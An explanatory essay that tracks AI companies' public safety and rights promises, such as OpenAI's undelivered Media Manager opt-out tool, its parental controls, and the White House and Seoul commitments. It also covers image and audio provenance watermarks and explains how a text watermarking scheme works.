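# Broken product promises by AI developers: safety and rights features that ship late or never, and how to track them

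## What counts as a broken product promise

A product promise is a company's public statement that it will deliver a stated feature, safeguard, document or resource. AI developers make many of them. They announce parental controls, ways for artists to keep their work out of training data, labels for synthetic images, and rules for when they will stop work on a dangerous model, often before any of these exist. Users, legislators and courts may give a company credit for an announcement long before they can see whether it delivered.

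Two promises by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had different outcomes. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators exclude their works from AI training, with a target of 2025. PetaPixel reported in *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) that the tool had not been released when 2025 began and that OpenAI had stopped mentioning it. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parents controls over their teenagers' accounts "within the next month". OpenAI released the controls on 29 September and announced them in *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

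### The parts of a promise

Whether a company has broken a promise depends on what it promised, and announcements often leave some of that unclear. It helps to separate who made the promise, what they promised, for whom, by when, and with what qualifications.

| Part | Media Manager, May 2024 | Parental controls, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | OpenAI, on its own website | OpenAI, on its own website |
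| What | A tool to register works and include them in AI training or exclude them | Linked accounts, behaviour rules for teenagers, switches for single features, alerts about acute distress |
| For whom | Creators and content owners | Parents of users aged 13 and over |
| By when | "by 2025" | "Within the next month" |
| Hedge | "Our goal is" | None |

"Our goal is to have the tool in place by 2025" describes an intention, and it could be true on the day OpenAI published it even if the tool came years late. "Parents will be able to" is a statement about the future that anyone could check on 2 October 2025. The Media Manager post contains both kinds of statement. OpenAI hedged only the date with "our goal", and said plainly that it was building the tool and that the tool "will enable creators and content owners" to state their wishes. A late tool would therefore have missed a goal, while one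 that never arrives would also contradict what OpenAI said the tool will do.

A dated goal still counts as a product promise, with the hedge recorded beside it, because otherwise any company could escape scrutiny by choosing softer wording, and the public easily overlooks the difference. An example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set itself in 2023 for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic could always revise the policy, but people easily got the impression that it had bound itself irrevocably, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February 2026 version. In that version, Anthropic (2026) describes the targets in its new safety roadmap as "public goals" and explicitly not as "hard commitments". It also makes a second promise, without a hedge, to grade its own progress openly.

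A promise often covers several features, and each needs its own check. In early September OpenAI wrote that parents would be able to disable features "including memory and chat history". The launch post describes switches for memory, voice mode, image generation and the use of conversations for training, but not for chat history. It also describes quiet hours, which OpenAI had not promised.

### Five kinds of promise

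- A dated feature comes with a time by which users should have it. OpenAI's parental controls, due within a month, are an example.
- An undated feature comes with no time, or one too vague to miss. When OpenAI launched the parental controls, it wrote that it was building age prediction, software that estimates whether a user is under 18, "over the coming months".
- A pledge of resources concerns money, staff or computing power. In July 2023, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, the company pledged to research on controlling superintelligent AI "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".
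- A pledge to publish concerns a document. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework, meaning rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, before a summit in France.
- A conditional pledge has the form "if X happens, we will do Y". The same 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

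These kinds of promise differ mainly in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone with an account can look for a promised feature, and a published document is nearly as easy to find, although its quality may be hard to judge. Outsiders can't see how a company allocates its computing power, so they had to rely on insiders to learn what happened to the 20% that OpenAI promised. About half a dozen people familiar with the research team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it.

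The company that makes a conditional pledge usually also decides whether the condition has been met. If keeping the pledge would be expensive, the company has a reason to decide that it hasn't. Even an honest company may be unable to tell. Anthropic found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but did not establish that it was high. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution in such cases. That is evidence of good faith, but outsiders had no agreed test to confirm or dispute the decision.

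### Seven statuses, and slippage

At any moment a promise has one of seven statuses.

| Status | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept on time | The company delivered what it had described by the date it gave |
| Kept late | The company delivered all of it, after that date |
| Kept in part | The company delivered some of the items, or delivered them to some of the people |
| Replaced | The company delivered something else instead, usually narrower |
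| Withdrawn | The company announced that it would no longer deliver, or struck the promise from its policy |
| Silent | The date passed and the company gave no word |
| Unverifiable | Outsiders cannot find out whether the company delivered |

Withdrawn and silent promises can fairly be called broken, and replaced ones usually can too. Late and partial delivery are lesser failures. Rating a promise "unverifiable" doesn't mean the company broke it, though a company that chose to promise something nobody can check is partly responsible for the doubt. A promise's status can also change, as when a silent promise becomes a late one on the day the feature appears.

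Slippage is the time between the promised date and the delivery date, or today if the company has delivered nothing. For a tool due on 1 January 2025 and still missing on 5 December 2026, it is about 23 months. The figure depends on how the promised date is read. "By 2025" most naturally means before that year begins, and PetaPixel read it that way, but a lenient reader could take it to mean some time in 2025, which would reduce the slippage by a year. A feature promised without a date has no slippage, so one can record only the time since the announcement.

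### Why companies announce early

In September 2025, OpenAI said it wanted to preview its plans for the next 120 days so that users "won't need to wait for launches to see where we're headed". Economists have studied early announcements for decades, mostly in the computer industry. "Vaporware" is the industry's mocking name for products that a firm announces long before it can sell them, and sometimes never sells.

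The dispute over whether premature product announcements do harm goes back to IBM, which the US Department of Justice accused of announcing its System/360 computers too early to hurt competitors. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) summarizes the main positions since then. Fisher and colleagues argued in 1983 that an announcement made in good faith can only help competition, even if the firm later fails to deliver, and that a firm that lied would soon lose credibility and sales. Farrell and Saloner replied in 1986 that even a truthful announcement can do harm when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, because people who wait for the new technology leave users of the old one worse off.

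Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) treated deliberate vaporware as a signal that persuades competitors not to develop their own product. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* likewise concludes that an established firm may make false announcements to keep others out of a market. Bayus, Jain and Rao also found that 47% of 123 important software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995 came more than three months late.

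Choi and colleagues asked when customers can believe an announcement. In their model a firm has a research ability θ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its next product will be good. Customers can buy an existing product now and enjoy a benefit w in each of two periods, 2w in total. Or they can wait, forgo the first w, and receive w + s in the second period, where s is what the new product adds. Waiting pays if s is larger than w. Customers do not know the quality in advance, so they work with an average:

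expected s = E(θ) × s(good) + (1 − E(θ)) × s(poor)

The firm always gains when more people wait for its product. If it meets its customers only once, it will call the product good regardless of its quality, and they will ignore the claim. If a second product will follow, reputation matters because customers use the first to revise their estimate of the firm's ability, θ. After a good product, the estimate becomes E(θ²)/E(θ). If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimate starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after a good product and falls to 1/3 after a poor one. A firm that admits its first product is poor loses sales immediately but keeps some trust for the next round, which matters most if it will probably have something good to sell then. Only firms above a cut-off ability therefore tell the truth about a weak product, and the rest exaggerate. Customers who understand this discount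 the announcements but still learn something from them, so early announcements always leave customers better off in the model.

This is a fairly strong defence of announcing early, but it depends on customers eventually seeing the product's true quality. Parents can test parental controls, but nobody outside OpenAI can count the processors its safety researchers use, so reputation puts little pressure on the company to keep that kind of pledge.

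The audience for a safeguard also differs from the customers in the model, since few people put off using a chatbot until an opt-out tool for artists arrives. The company is asking critics, regulators and possible plaintiffs to be patient, and an announcement may calm them even if the safeguard never ships. TechCrunch's reporting on Media Manager, quoted in *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025), is some evidence of this: OpenAI intended the tool to fend off some of its fiercest critics, and it might have shielded the company from lawsuits, but a former employee did not think it was a priority and could not remember anyone working on it. However, the employee is unnamed and was recalling a single project, and OpenAI had warned at the start that the tool would need "cutting-edge machine learning research", which can fail.

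### When a missed date is defensible

Releasing a safeguard late can be better than rushing it. When OpenAI's systems detect that a teenager may be considering self-harm, a small team reviews the case and may contact the parents. OpenAI conceded that it would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger. A company that rushed such a feature to meet a deadline could frighten many families needlessly or miss teenagers who are in danger. Delaying the release by three months for more testing would be reasonable to avoid those errors.

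Punishing missed dates also risks teaching companies to promise less. *Software Preannouncements and Their Impact on Customers' Perceptions and Vendor Reputation* (Hoxmeier, 2000) describes how vendors must balance the need to inform the market against the harm that unfulfilled promises do. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed a product's launch date and found that news of the delay cut their market value by 5.25% on average. A cautious company could conclude that "over the coming months" is the safest date to give. Anthropic's move from commitments to goals may look like an example of this, but the company gave other reasons, including unclear thresholds, slow government action and safeguards that no company could put in place alone.

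Neither argument justifies saying nothing about a delay. A company that needs more time can easily publish a new date and a reason, and the public loses much less that way than when the company stops talking about the feature.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

Governments have also collected promises from many companies at once. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists those that joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth company in July 2024.

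The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments by AI companies. The companies agreed to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish a report on every significant new model, prioritise research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

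The details narrow these commitments considerably. Where the July version mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than GPT-4 and anything else then on the market. The commitment on recognising AI content leaves out text and applies only to systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", with no deadline for developing one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, and had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score companies. They also point out that voluntary measures carry no penalty and that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor these. The companies intend the commitments to last until regulation covers the same issues, and the commitments have outlasted the Biden administration's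 executive order on AI, which was rescinded.

The UK government, together with South Korea, announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024 in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Of the first 16 signatories, nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai signed in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

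The Seoul commitments cover fewer topics than the White House list but are more precise. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publishing a safety framework by the summit in France, held in February 2025. The framework has to name the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company will stay below them and what it will do if it cannot. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that studies the safety of frontier models. Ten of the twelve were among the original 16 signatories. Only eight of the frameworks contained conditions for halting development, although every signatory had promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not control.

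The Seoul text contains no penalty either. Its signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", but a company that changes course must publicly explain why.

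## OpenAI's Media Manager for creators

OpenAI announced Media Manager on 7 May 2024, two weeks before it signed the Seoul commitments. It was already facing lawsuits over the works it had used to train its models. Two of the best known were filed by the Authors Guild in September 2023 and the New York Times that December (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI argued then, and still argues, that such training is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It repeated this view in the announcement and offered Media Manager as part of a "social contract for content in the AI age".

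### A goal in May, a plan in June

OpenAI's announcement described the launch date, "by 2025", as a goal. The company was firmer four weeks later, after two of its executives met officials of the US Copyright Office on 28 May, while the Office was studying AI. In OpenAI's *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024), a letter dated 4 June, Tom Rubin, the company's chief of intellectual property and content, wrote that "we plan to launch Media Manager in early 2025" and to offer it to copyright owners worldwide.

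A missed launch plan is harder to excuse than a missed goal, because a plan implies that the company has assessed the work and thinks the date is realistic. The letter also narrows the date, since "early 2025" excludes the end of that year. But it helps OpenAI in one respect, because the date Rubin gave had not yet passed when PetaPixel reported on 6 January 2025 that the company had missed its deadline. If early 2025 ends in March, the delay as of 5 December 2026 is about 20 months, compared with 23 on the strict reading of the announcement.

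The Copyright Office advises Congress, and its study could influence whether lawmakers gave creators new rights against AI developers. Within a month of announcing Media Manager, OpenAI opened its meeting with the Office by citing the tool as a reason to trust the company with creators' choices. Anyone tracking promises should record the letter alongside the blog post, whether or not a court would call the statement deceptive.

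Rubin also described a more ambitious product that would let owners state their wishes for specific works, in any medium and anywhere on the internet. OpenAI was exploring whether other AI companies could share the preferences it collected, and considering whether to extend the tool to digital impersonation. It would be unfair to hold the company to those two ideas, which it had not promised, but fair to hold it to the launch, the worldwide offer and the coverage of all media, because Rubin stated them as the plan.

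### What the tool had to do

OpenAI has not published a design for Media Manager, but the announcement and the letter imply a sequence of steps:

1. An owner tells OpenAI which works are theirs and whether the company may use them in research and training.
2. OpenAI checks that the claim is true.
3. Software finds each work in the data OpenAI has collected, whether text, image, audio or video, including copies on sites that the owner has never heard of.
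4. OpenAI leaves those copies out, or keeps them in, when it next trains a model.

Checking ownership is hard because copyright arises automatically when someone creates a work, so OpenAI has no complete register to check claims against. Several people can also hold rights in the same item. A songwriter may want a song excluded while the record company that owns the recording wants it included. Without any check, people could claim works they don't own. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), which contains its submission to a British government consultation, acknowledges that an opt-out system would need safeguards to ensure that people own the rights they claim.

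The research problem is finding copies of a work. A computer can easily recognise an exact duplicate of a file, but the match fails if someone crops the picture or saves it in another format. Rubin told the Copyright Office that Media Manager would identify works by how people perceive them and would not rely on labels that others could remove. This requires a fingerprint, a compact description of the content itself, such as the pattern of light and dark in a photograph, that stays nearly the same when the file changes. The software also needs a threshold for how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. A stricter threshold reduces confusion between different works but misses more altered copies.

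Text is also difficult to handle, because a review may quote two paragraphs of a novel and a fan may retell the whole plot without copying a sentence. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was building the tool because of content that people have quoted, remixed, reposted or "used as inspiration". A program can look for quotations, but inspiration usually involves no copying, and the tool would have had to draw a line that copyright lawyers argue about case by case.

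OpenAI told the British government that nobody can currently make a model "forget" the patterns it has learned from a work, and that an opt-out should therefore apply only to future training. This means an opt-out tool that arrives two years late protects creators less than one delivered on time. OpenAI has released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra since it announced Media Manager, and a later opt-out would not affect any work already used to train them.

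### Why robots.txt and the image form fall short

Website owners could already ask crawlers to stay away by using robots.txt, a short text file that lists which automated crawlers may visit which pages. Crawler operators choose whether to comply. OpenAI began honouring these rules for AI training in the summer of 2023. It wrote in the Media Manager announcement that it takes them into account each time it trains a new model.

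Robots.txt only helps people who control a website. A photographer whose picture appears in a newspaper, on a fan page and on a social network cannot edit those sites' robots.txt files. Even if the photographer blocks crawlers from their own site, OpenAI can still collect the picture from the other three. Site owners have had to either learn the name of every company's crawler and write a rule for each, or block all unknown crawlers regardless of their purpose.

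OpenAI added in its British submission that robots.txt cannot distinguish between different files on a website. This overstates the problem, since a rule can name a single path. But only someone who runs the site can write the rule, and it doesn't cover copies elsewhere. OpenAI's objection to labels inside files is sounder, because platforms often strip the labels when they reformat or rehost content, and existing copies have none.

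Artists could also use a form that OpenAI introduced around the launch of its image generator DALL-E 3. PetaPixel reported that photographers had to submit each picture they wanted excluded, together with a detailed description. This is hardly practical for someone with twenty thousand photographs. The form applied to individual works rather than websites, as Media Manager would have, but it left nearly all the labour to the owner and covered only images.

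OpenAI also told the Copyright Office that it avoids sites it knows to have paywalls, sites known for infringement, and domains that copyright owners have reported for hosting infringing copies. These filters may keep out much pirated material, but they don't help an illustrator whose work is on ordinary public websites with permission, because the illustrator agreed to the display without deciding anything about training.

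### From "still in development" to silence

A spokesperson told TechCrunch in August 2024 that Media Manager was "still in development", which PetaPixel describes as the last update. In January 2025, TechCrunch reported that staff had not treated the tool as a priority.

The British Parliament then gave OpenAI an obvious opportunity to mention Media Manager. The government had proposed to let AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners reserved their rights, and two parliamentary committees held a joint session on the plan in February 2025. *SITC Chair writes to Google, OpenAI on AI, copyright* (Mann, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Google declined to attend because the consultation was still open. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, afterwards wrote to both companies that the plan depended on "suitable technological solutions being developed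 at speed" and that it was critical to know whether they believed they could achieve this.

OpenAI's *Our response to the UK's copyright consultation* (2025) announced that the company had replied on 2 April by sending the committee the submission it had filed on 25 February. The 18-page submission covered how owners might reserve their rights, which technical standards were under discussion and how much work compliance would take, but it never mentioned Media Manager. In it, OpenAI wrote that no machine-readable standard for AI training was working at scale, "especially at the level of individual works", and that creating one would take substantial investment and coordination. Less than nine months earlier, OpenAI had told the Copyright Office that it was building a product for individual works, due at about this time.

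This omission is better evidence than an unnamed former employee's memory, because the submission was OpenAI's own considered account of the problem. But it doesn't prove that OpenAI had abandoned the project. The company was arguing against an opt-out law, partly because it said such systems are impractical, and promising one within weeks would have weakened its argument.

OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 October 2026 with a different kind of control. In OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, it announced that it would honour a shared signal in robots.txt. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes that a site should name a purpose on the line where it would normally name a crawler:

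```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

A site with these lines refuses AI training on all its pages except those in its press kit. Kevin Kelley, who wrote the proposal, works at Anthropic. Google and Microsoft announced their support for it on the same day. Rijo (2026) compares the companies' dates in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google intends to start early that year. Anthropic has begun the work but has not named a date, and OpenAI aims to finish "in the coming months".

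The signal removes the need for a separate rule for each company. OpenAI had called for such a "one stop shop" in its British submission. Its reach is otherwise modest. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the proposal has no official status at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. Cooper also objects that the signal contains no separate choice about search, although the companies that run almost all web search support the signal. Publishers may care as much about chatbots that look up and summarise their articles as about training. Google will apply the signal to some such answers in its Gemini products, according to Rijo, but OpenAI has promised to apply it only to training.

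The signal is hardly a replacement for Media Manager. OpenAI doesn't present it as one, and its post does not mention Media Manager. The signal is also for website operators, whom robots.txt already served. OpenAI justified Media Manager by pointing to creators who do not control the sites where their work appears, and those creators have gained nothing directly from the signal. As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have released Media Manager, set a new date or cancelled it, so the promise counts as silent.

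### The objection that opt-outs burden creators

Some creators did not want the tool even if it worked. *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* (Goldman, 2024) collected reactions the day after the announcement. One musician compared OpenAI to a burglar who, after the burglary, asks the victims to fill in a form listing what not to steal. An artist said the company should ask first and pay for licences.

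Ed Newton-Rex founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies which train on licensed material. In remarks quoted by PetaPixel, he said of Media Manager that most creators "will never even hear about it, let alone use it", but that OpenAI would still point to the tool to defend its use of their work. The concern is that if owners must act to keep a work out, the work of everyone who is busy, badly informed or dead stays in, and the company can treat their silence as consent.

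Software that found every copy of a photograph would have saved its owner a lot of work, and sharing preferences between companies, as OpenAI was exploring, would have saved more. But owners would still have had to know about Media Manager and register, so Newton-Rex's complaint about the default would stand even if OpenAI had launched the tool on time.

OpenAI replies that asking first would not work either. It told the Copyright Office that partnerships could not supply enough data for advanced models. It told the British government that a licensing regime would favour the largest technology firms, which can afford to pay and already own large stores of data. This may well be true, but it shows only that licensing would be expensive for OpenAI and its smaller rivals, and creators could reasonably answer that the expense does not justify taking their work for free.

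In the same submission, OpenAI warned that if owners could reserve their rights collectively and "easily", most copyrighted data might become unavailable for training. Media Manager was supposed to make exclusion easy, so the better it worked, the more training data OpenAI stood to lose. The company therefore had a commercial reason to let the project stall, even if its engineers could have finished it. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the conflict of interest is a reason to want outside pressure, such as a public deadline, on promises of this kind.

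### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI can fairly say that it attempted something no one had done. It warned in the announcement that the tool would require machine learning research. An intellectual property lawyer consulted by TechCrunch agreed that the project was ambitious, noting that even YouTube and TikTok struggle with content identification. Those platforms compare uploads with reference files that owners supply. OpenAI would have had to search trillions of words, plus images, sound and video, and apply the results again whenever it changed its data. In its British submission, OpenAI described the likely consequence as a cycle of verification, removal and retraining.

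False matches would do less harm at OpenAI, however, than at YouTube, where an innocent person may lose an audience or income. If OpenAI wrongly excludes a picture from training, it loses one picture out of a vast collection. It could therefore have set a loose threshold and accepted many false matches, at least for owners whose identity it had verified, and it could have started with photographs and added other media later. A limited release by early 2025 would have partly kept the promise, and the technical difficulty of the full tool does not explain why OpenAI offered nothing.

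The unsettled law is perhaps a better excuse. In April 2025, a dozen copyright cases against OpenAI were combined before a single judge in Manhattan. Hendrix reports that in September 2026 the parties asked the judge to decide without a trial whether training is fair use. The question was still open in early November. If OpenAI wins, it needs no permission in the United States, and offering an opt-out remains voluntary. If it loses, leaving out the works of people who object may not be enough, because it may need a licence from everyone whose work it uses. Either result would make an expensive opt-out system less useful to the company than it looked in 2024.

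OpenAI is meanwhile promoting the argument that AI training is fair use. *OpenAI Touts Briefs Backing Fair Use for AI Training* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports that the company published excerpts from 20 court filings in favour of fair use on the same day it announced the shared signal. OpenAI can consistently offer creators a choice while denying that it has a duty to, and it said both in the original announcement. But creators depend on the company's goodwill for as long as its legal argument holds.

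European law may have given OpenAI a firmer motive at the start. EU copyright rules let developers mine works that they can lawfully access unless the owners have reserved their rights. Goldman reports that Aviya Skowron, then head of policy at the AI research group EleutherAI, told followers in May 2024 that Media Manager was a response to these rules and to the EU's AI Act. If so, the rules later proved easier to satisfy. Cooper writes that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to respecting the machine-readable preferences that websites express. A company can do that by obeying robots.txt, without having to recognise individual photographs.

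The vast majority of Britain's creative industries rejected the government's opt-out proposal, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). In March 2026, a House of Lords committee urged ministers to rule out an opt-out and promote licensing instead, as reported in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse*. OpenAI might reasonably have concluded that creators no longer wanted Media Manager, and perhaps few of them ever did.

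These are all good reasons to delay or cancel Media Manager, but they do not explain OpenAI's silence about it. The lawsuits, the European rules and the need for new research all existed when OpenAI set its target date on 7 May 2024, and the company repeated the plan to the Copyright Office four weeks later.

### Google-Extended and the Sora promises

In September 2023, Google introduced a more modest control called Google-Extended. Website owners can name it in their robots.txt file to stop Google from using their pages to improve its AI models, at first those behind its chatbot Bard and its Vertex AI service for businesses. Google's ordinary crawler still visits the site, so publishers can refuse this use without disappearing from Google's search results. Publishers could already use the control when Google announced it, so there was no promised release to delay.

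The main weakness of Google-Extended, as with every robots.txt rule, is that it covers websites rather than individual works, so it did nothing for an illustrator without a website. It addressed far fewer of the needs OpenAI described in 2024 than Media Manager was supposed to, but publishers could use it, while Media Manager has never been available to creators.

| Control | What it covers | Who can use it | Promised date | Position in December 2026 |
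|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended | Pages of a website, for Google's AI models | Website operators | None, announced at launch | Released in September 2023 |
| Media Manager | Individual works in four media, wherever copies appear | Any copyright owner | "By 2025", then "early 2025" | Silent |
| Sora controls and revenue share | Characters in generated videos | Owners of the characters | No fixed date | Sora closed in March 2026 |
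| Shared robots.txt signal, at OpenAI | Pages of a website, for AI training | Website operators | "In the coming months" | Announced |

OpenAI made its next large promise to rights holders in October 2025, shortly after it launched the Sora app, which generated short videos from users' written descriptions. Many of the videos featured well-known characters from films and games. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised rights holders finer control over how users could generate their characters, and a share of the revenue if they agreed to take part. He set no firm date but said OpenAI planned to start sharing revenue very soon.

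These controls covered what a model produced, not the training data that Media Manager was meant to address. A studio that kept its characters out of users' videos could still have its films in the training data. The revenue share did give owners a reason to permit use of their work, which Media Manager never did.

OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026, less than six months after the promise. This removed the immediate need for controls, since users could no longer make the videos, but it also ended the income that was supposed to fund the revenue share. Unless OpenAI had already paid owners privately, the revenue share counts as withdrawn.

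## OpenAI's watermarks and detection tools

In July 2023, ten months before it announced Media Manager, OpenAI made two promises as part of the White House commitments. It would develop provenance signals to help people recognise "audio or visual content" made by its systems, and tools or APIs (interfaces for other software) to check whether a particular item came from them. The promises did not cover sound that people should recognise as artificial anyway, such as the default voices of AI assistants.

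OpenAI broke no promise when it later withheld a watermark for ChatGPT's writing, because the commitment left out text. *StealthInk* (2025), which proposes its own text watermark, cites a news report and wrongly states that OpenAI, Google and Meta "have committed to watermarking text generated by their models". In January 2023, OpenAI had released a classifier to detect AI text from the wording alone. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July because of its low accuracy. The White House announced the commitments the next day.

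### Pictures first, sound later

OpenAI's first step, in early 2024, was to attach signed metadata to every picture made with DALL-E 3. The metadata uses a format called C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains it. The software records which tool made the picture and when, computes a fingerprint of the file, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature, and forging one without the key is practically impossible. The record also shows later edits. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gives the example of a picture of a caterpillar to which a user adds a Santa hat. The metadata then shows that someone edited the picture and how.

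C2PA's weakness is that the file stores the record separately from the pixels, so a screenshot copies the picture without the record.

On 7 May 2024, the day it announced Media Manager, OpenAI opened applications for access to an image detector, which was another classifier. It recognised about 98% of DALL-E 3 pictures and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of pictures not made by AI. But it attributed 5% to 10% of pictures from other companies' models to DALL-E 3, a serious fault in a tool meant to show whether something came from OpenAI. Only research laboratories and research-oriented journalism nonprofits could apply.

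The public had to wait two more years. On 19 May 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company's images would carry SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. SynthID changes an image's pixels in a pattern too faint to see, so the mark can survive a screenshot. A detector can then check for that pattern instead of relying on the picture's style. The same day, OpenAI released a public web page where anyone can check an image for C2PA metadata and SynthID. On 31 July it added SynthID to its tools' audio output, extended the checker to audio files, and gave developers access through an API.

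| Part of the pledge | What OpenAI delivered | Time since July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal on images | C2PA metadata, by early May 2024 | Under 10 months |
| | SynthID watermark, 19 May 2026 | 34 months |
| Tool to check images | Classifier for approved testers, 7 May 2024 | 9½ months |
| | Public checker, 19 May 2026 | 34 months |
| Signal on audio | Watermark in Voice Engine, a voice model in limited preview, by May 2024 | Under 10 months |
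| | SynthID on audio from ChatGPT and the API, 31 July 2026 | 36 months |
| Tool to check audio | Public checker and API, 31 July 2026 | 36 months |
| Signal on video | C2PA metadata and visible marks in Sora, from December 2024 | 17 months |
| Tool to check video | None for the public before Sora closed | Not delivered |

The pledge had no deadline, so these figures don't measure slippage, and how bad they look depends on how one reads the pledge. The companies promised to "develop" tools. OpenAI had developed one for images within ten months and had an internal search tool for videos, so on a literal reading it kept its word, and fairly quickly for images. But the commitment was meant to help people know what they are looking at, and a detector that only approved testers can use does little for someone who sees a suspicious photograph online. Judged by that purpose, OpenAI kept the promise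 for images and audio after about three years, and only partly for video.

Some of the delay is defensible. If millions of people had used the 2024 classifier on genuine photographs, an error rate of 0.5% would have wrongly labeled thousands of them as AI-generated. A watermark is a better basis for a public tool, and OpenAI says it spent the intervening time testing accuracy and reliability. But Google had introduced SynthID for images in August 2023, so the technique was available almost from the start, although a competitor owned it.

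Also unlike the classifier, the checker gives no verdict when it finds no signal, because someone may have removed the signal or made the picture before OpenAI added any. In May OpenAI said that "in the upcoming months" it aimed to support efforts to make verification work across companies. In early December the checker accepted images, audio files and PDFs, but still looked only for signals from OpenAI's own tools.

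### The text watermark OpenAI kept back

OpenAI had a text watermark that it did not release. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at the company from 2022 to 2024, described a method in a public lecture in November 2022 and said his colleague Hendrik Kirchner had built a prototype.

Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes a Wall Street Journal report of 4 August 2024, which said that OpenAI had debated the project internally for roughly two years and that the tool had been ready for about one. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person familiar with the matter told the newspaper. According to internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT wrote enough new text.

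The same documents described two surveys from April 2023, which Willison (2024) identifies as key to the decision. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users, of whom 69% expected such technology to cause false accusations and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not.

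Survey answers are poor evidence of what people will do, and the users may have exaggerated. Still, such a result gives each company a reason to wait for its competitors to add watermarks first.

### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every candidate a probability, and the software then draws one at random. Aaronson's scheme replaces the random draw with numbers that look random but that anyone holding a secret key can reproduce:

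1. The software combines the key with the last few tokens and computes a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The same key and the same preceding tokens always give the same numbers.
2. For each candidate it calculates r^(1/p), where p is the probability that the model gave the word.
3. It writes the word with the largest result.

Suppose the model is choosing between "happy", with a probability of 0.7, and "glad", with 0.3. The key gives "happy" an r of 0.5 and "glad" an r of 0.8.

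happy: 0.5^(1/0.7) = 0.372

glad: 0.8^(1/0.3) = 0.475

"Glad" wins, although the model gave it a lower probability. Other preceding words would give different numbers, and over many such choices "happy" would still win 70% of the time. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, explains this by treating the choice as a race. Each word has to run a distance of ln(1/r) at speed p. "Happy" needs 0.693/0.7 = 0.99 units of time and "glad" needs 0.223/0.3 = 0.74, so "glad" finishes first. When every r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the finishing times follow an exponential distribution, and each word's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed. Since the speeds are the model's probabilities, the watermark doesn't change how likely each word is to be chosen.

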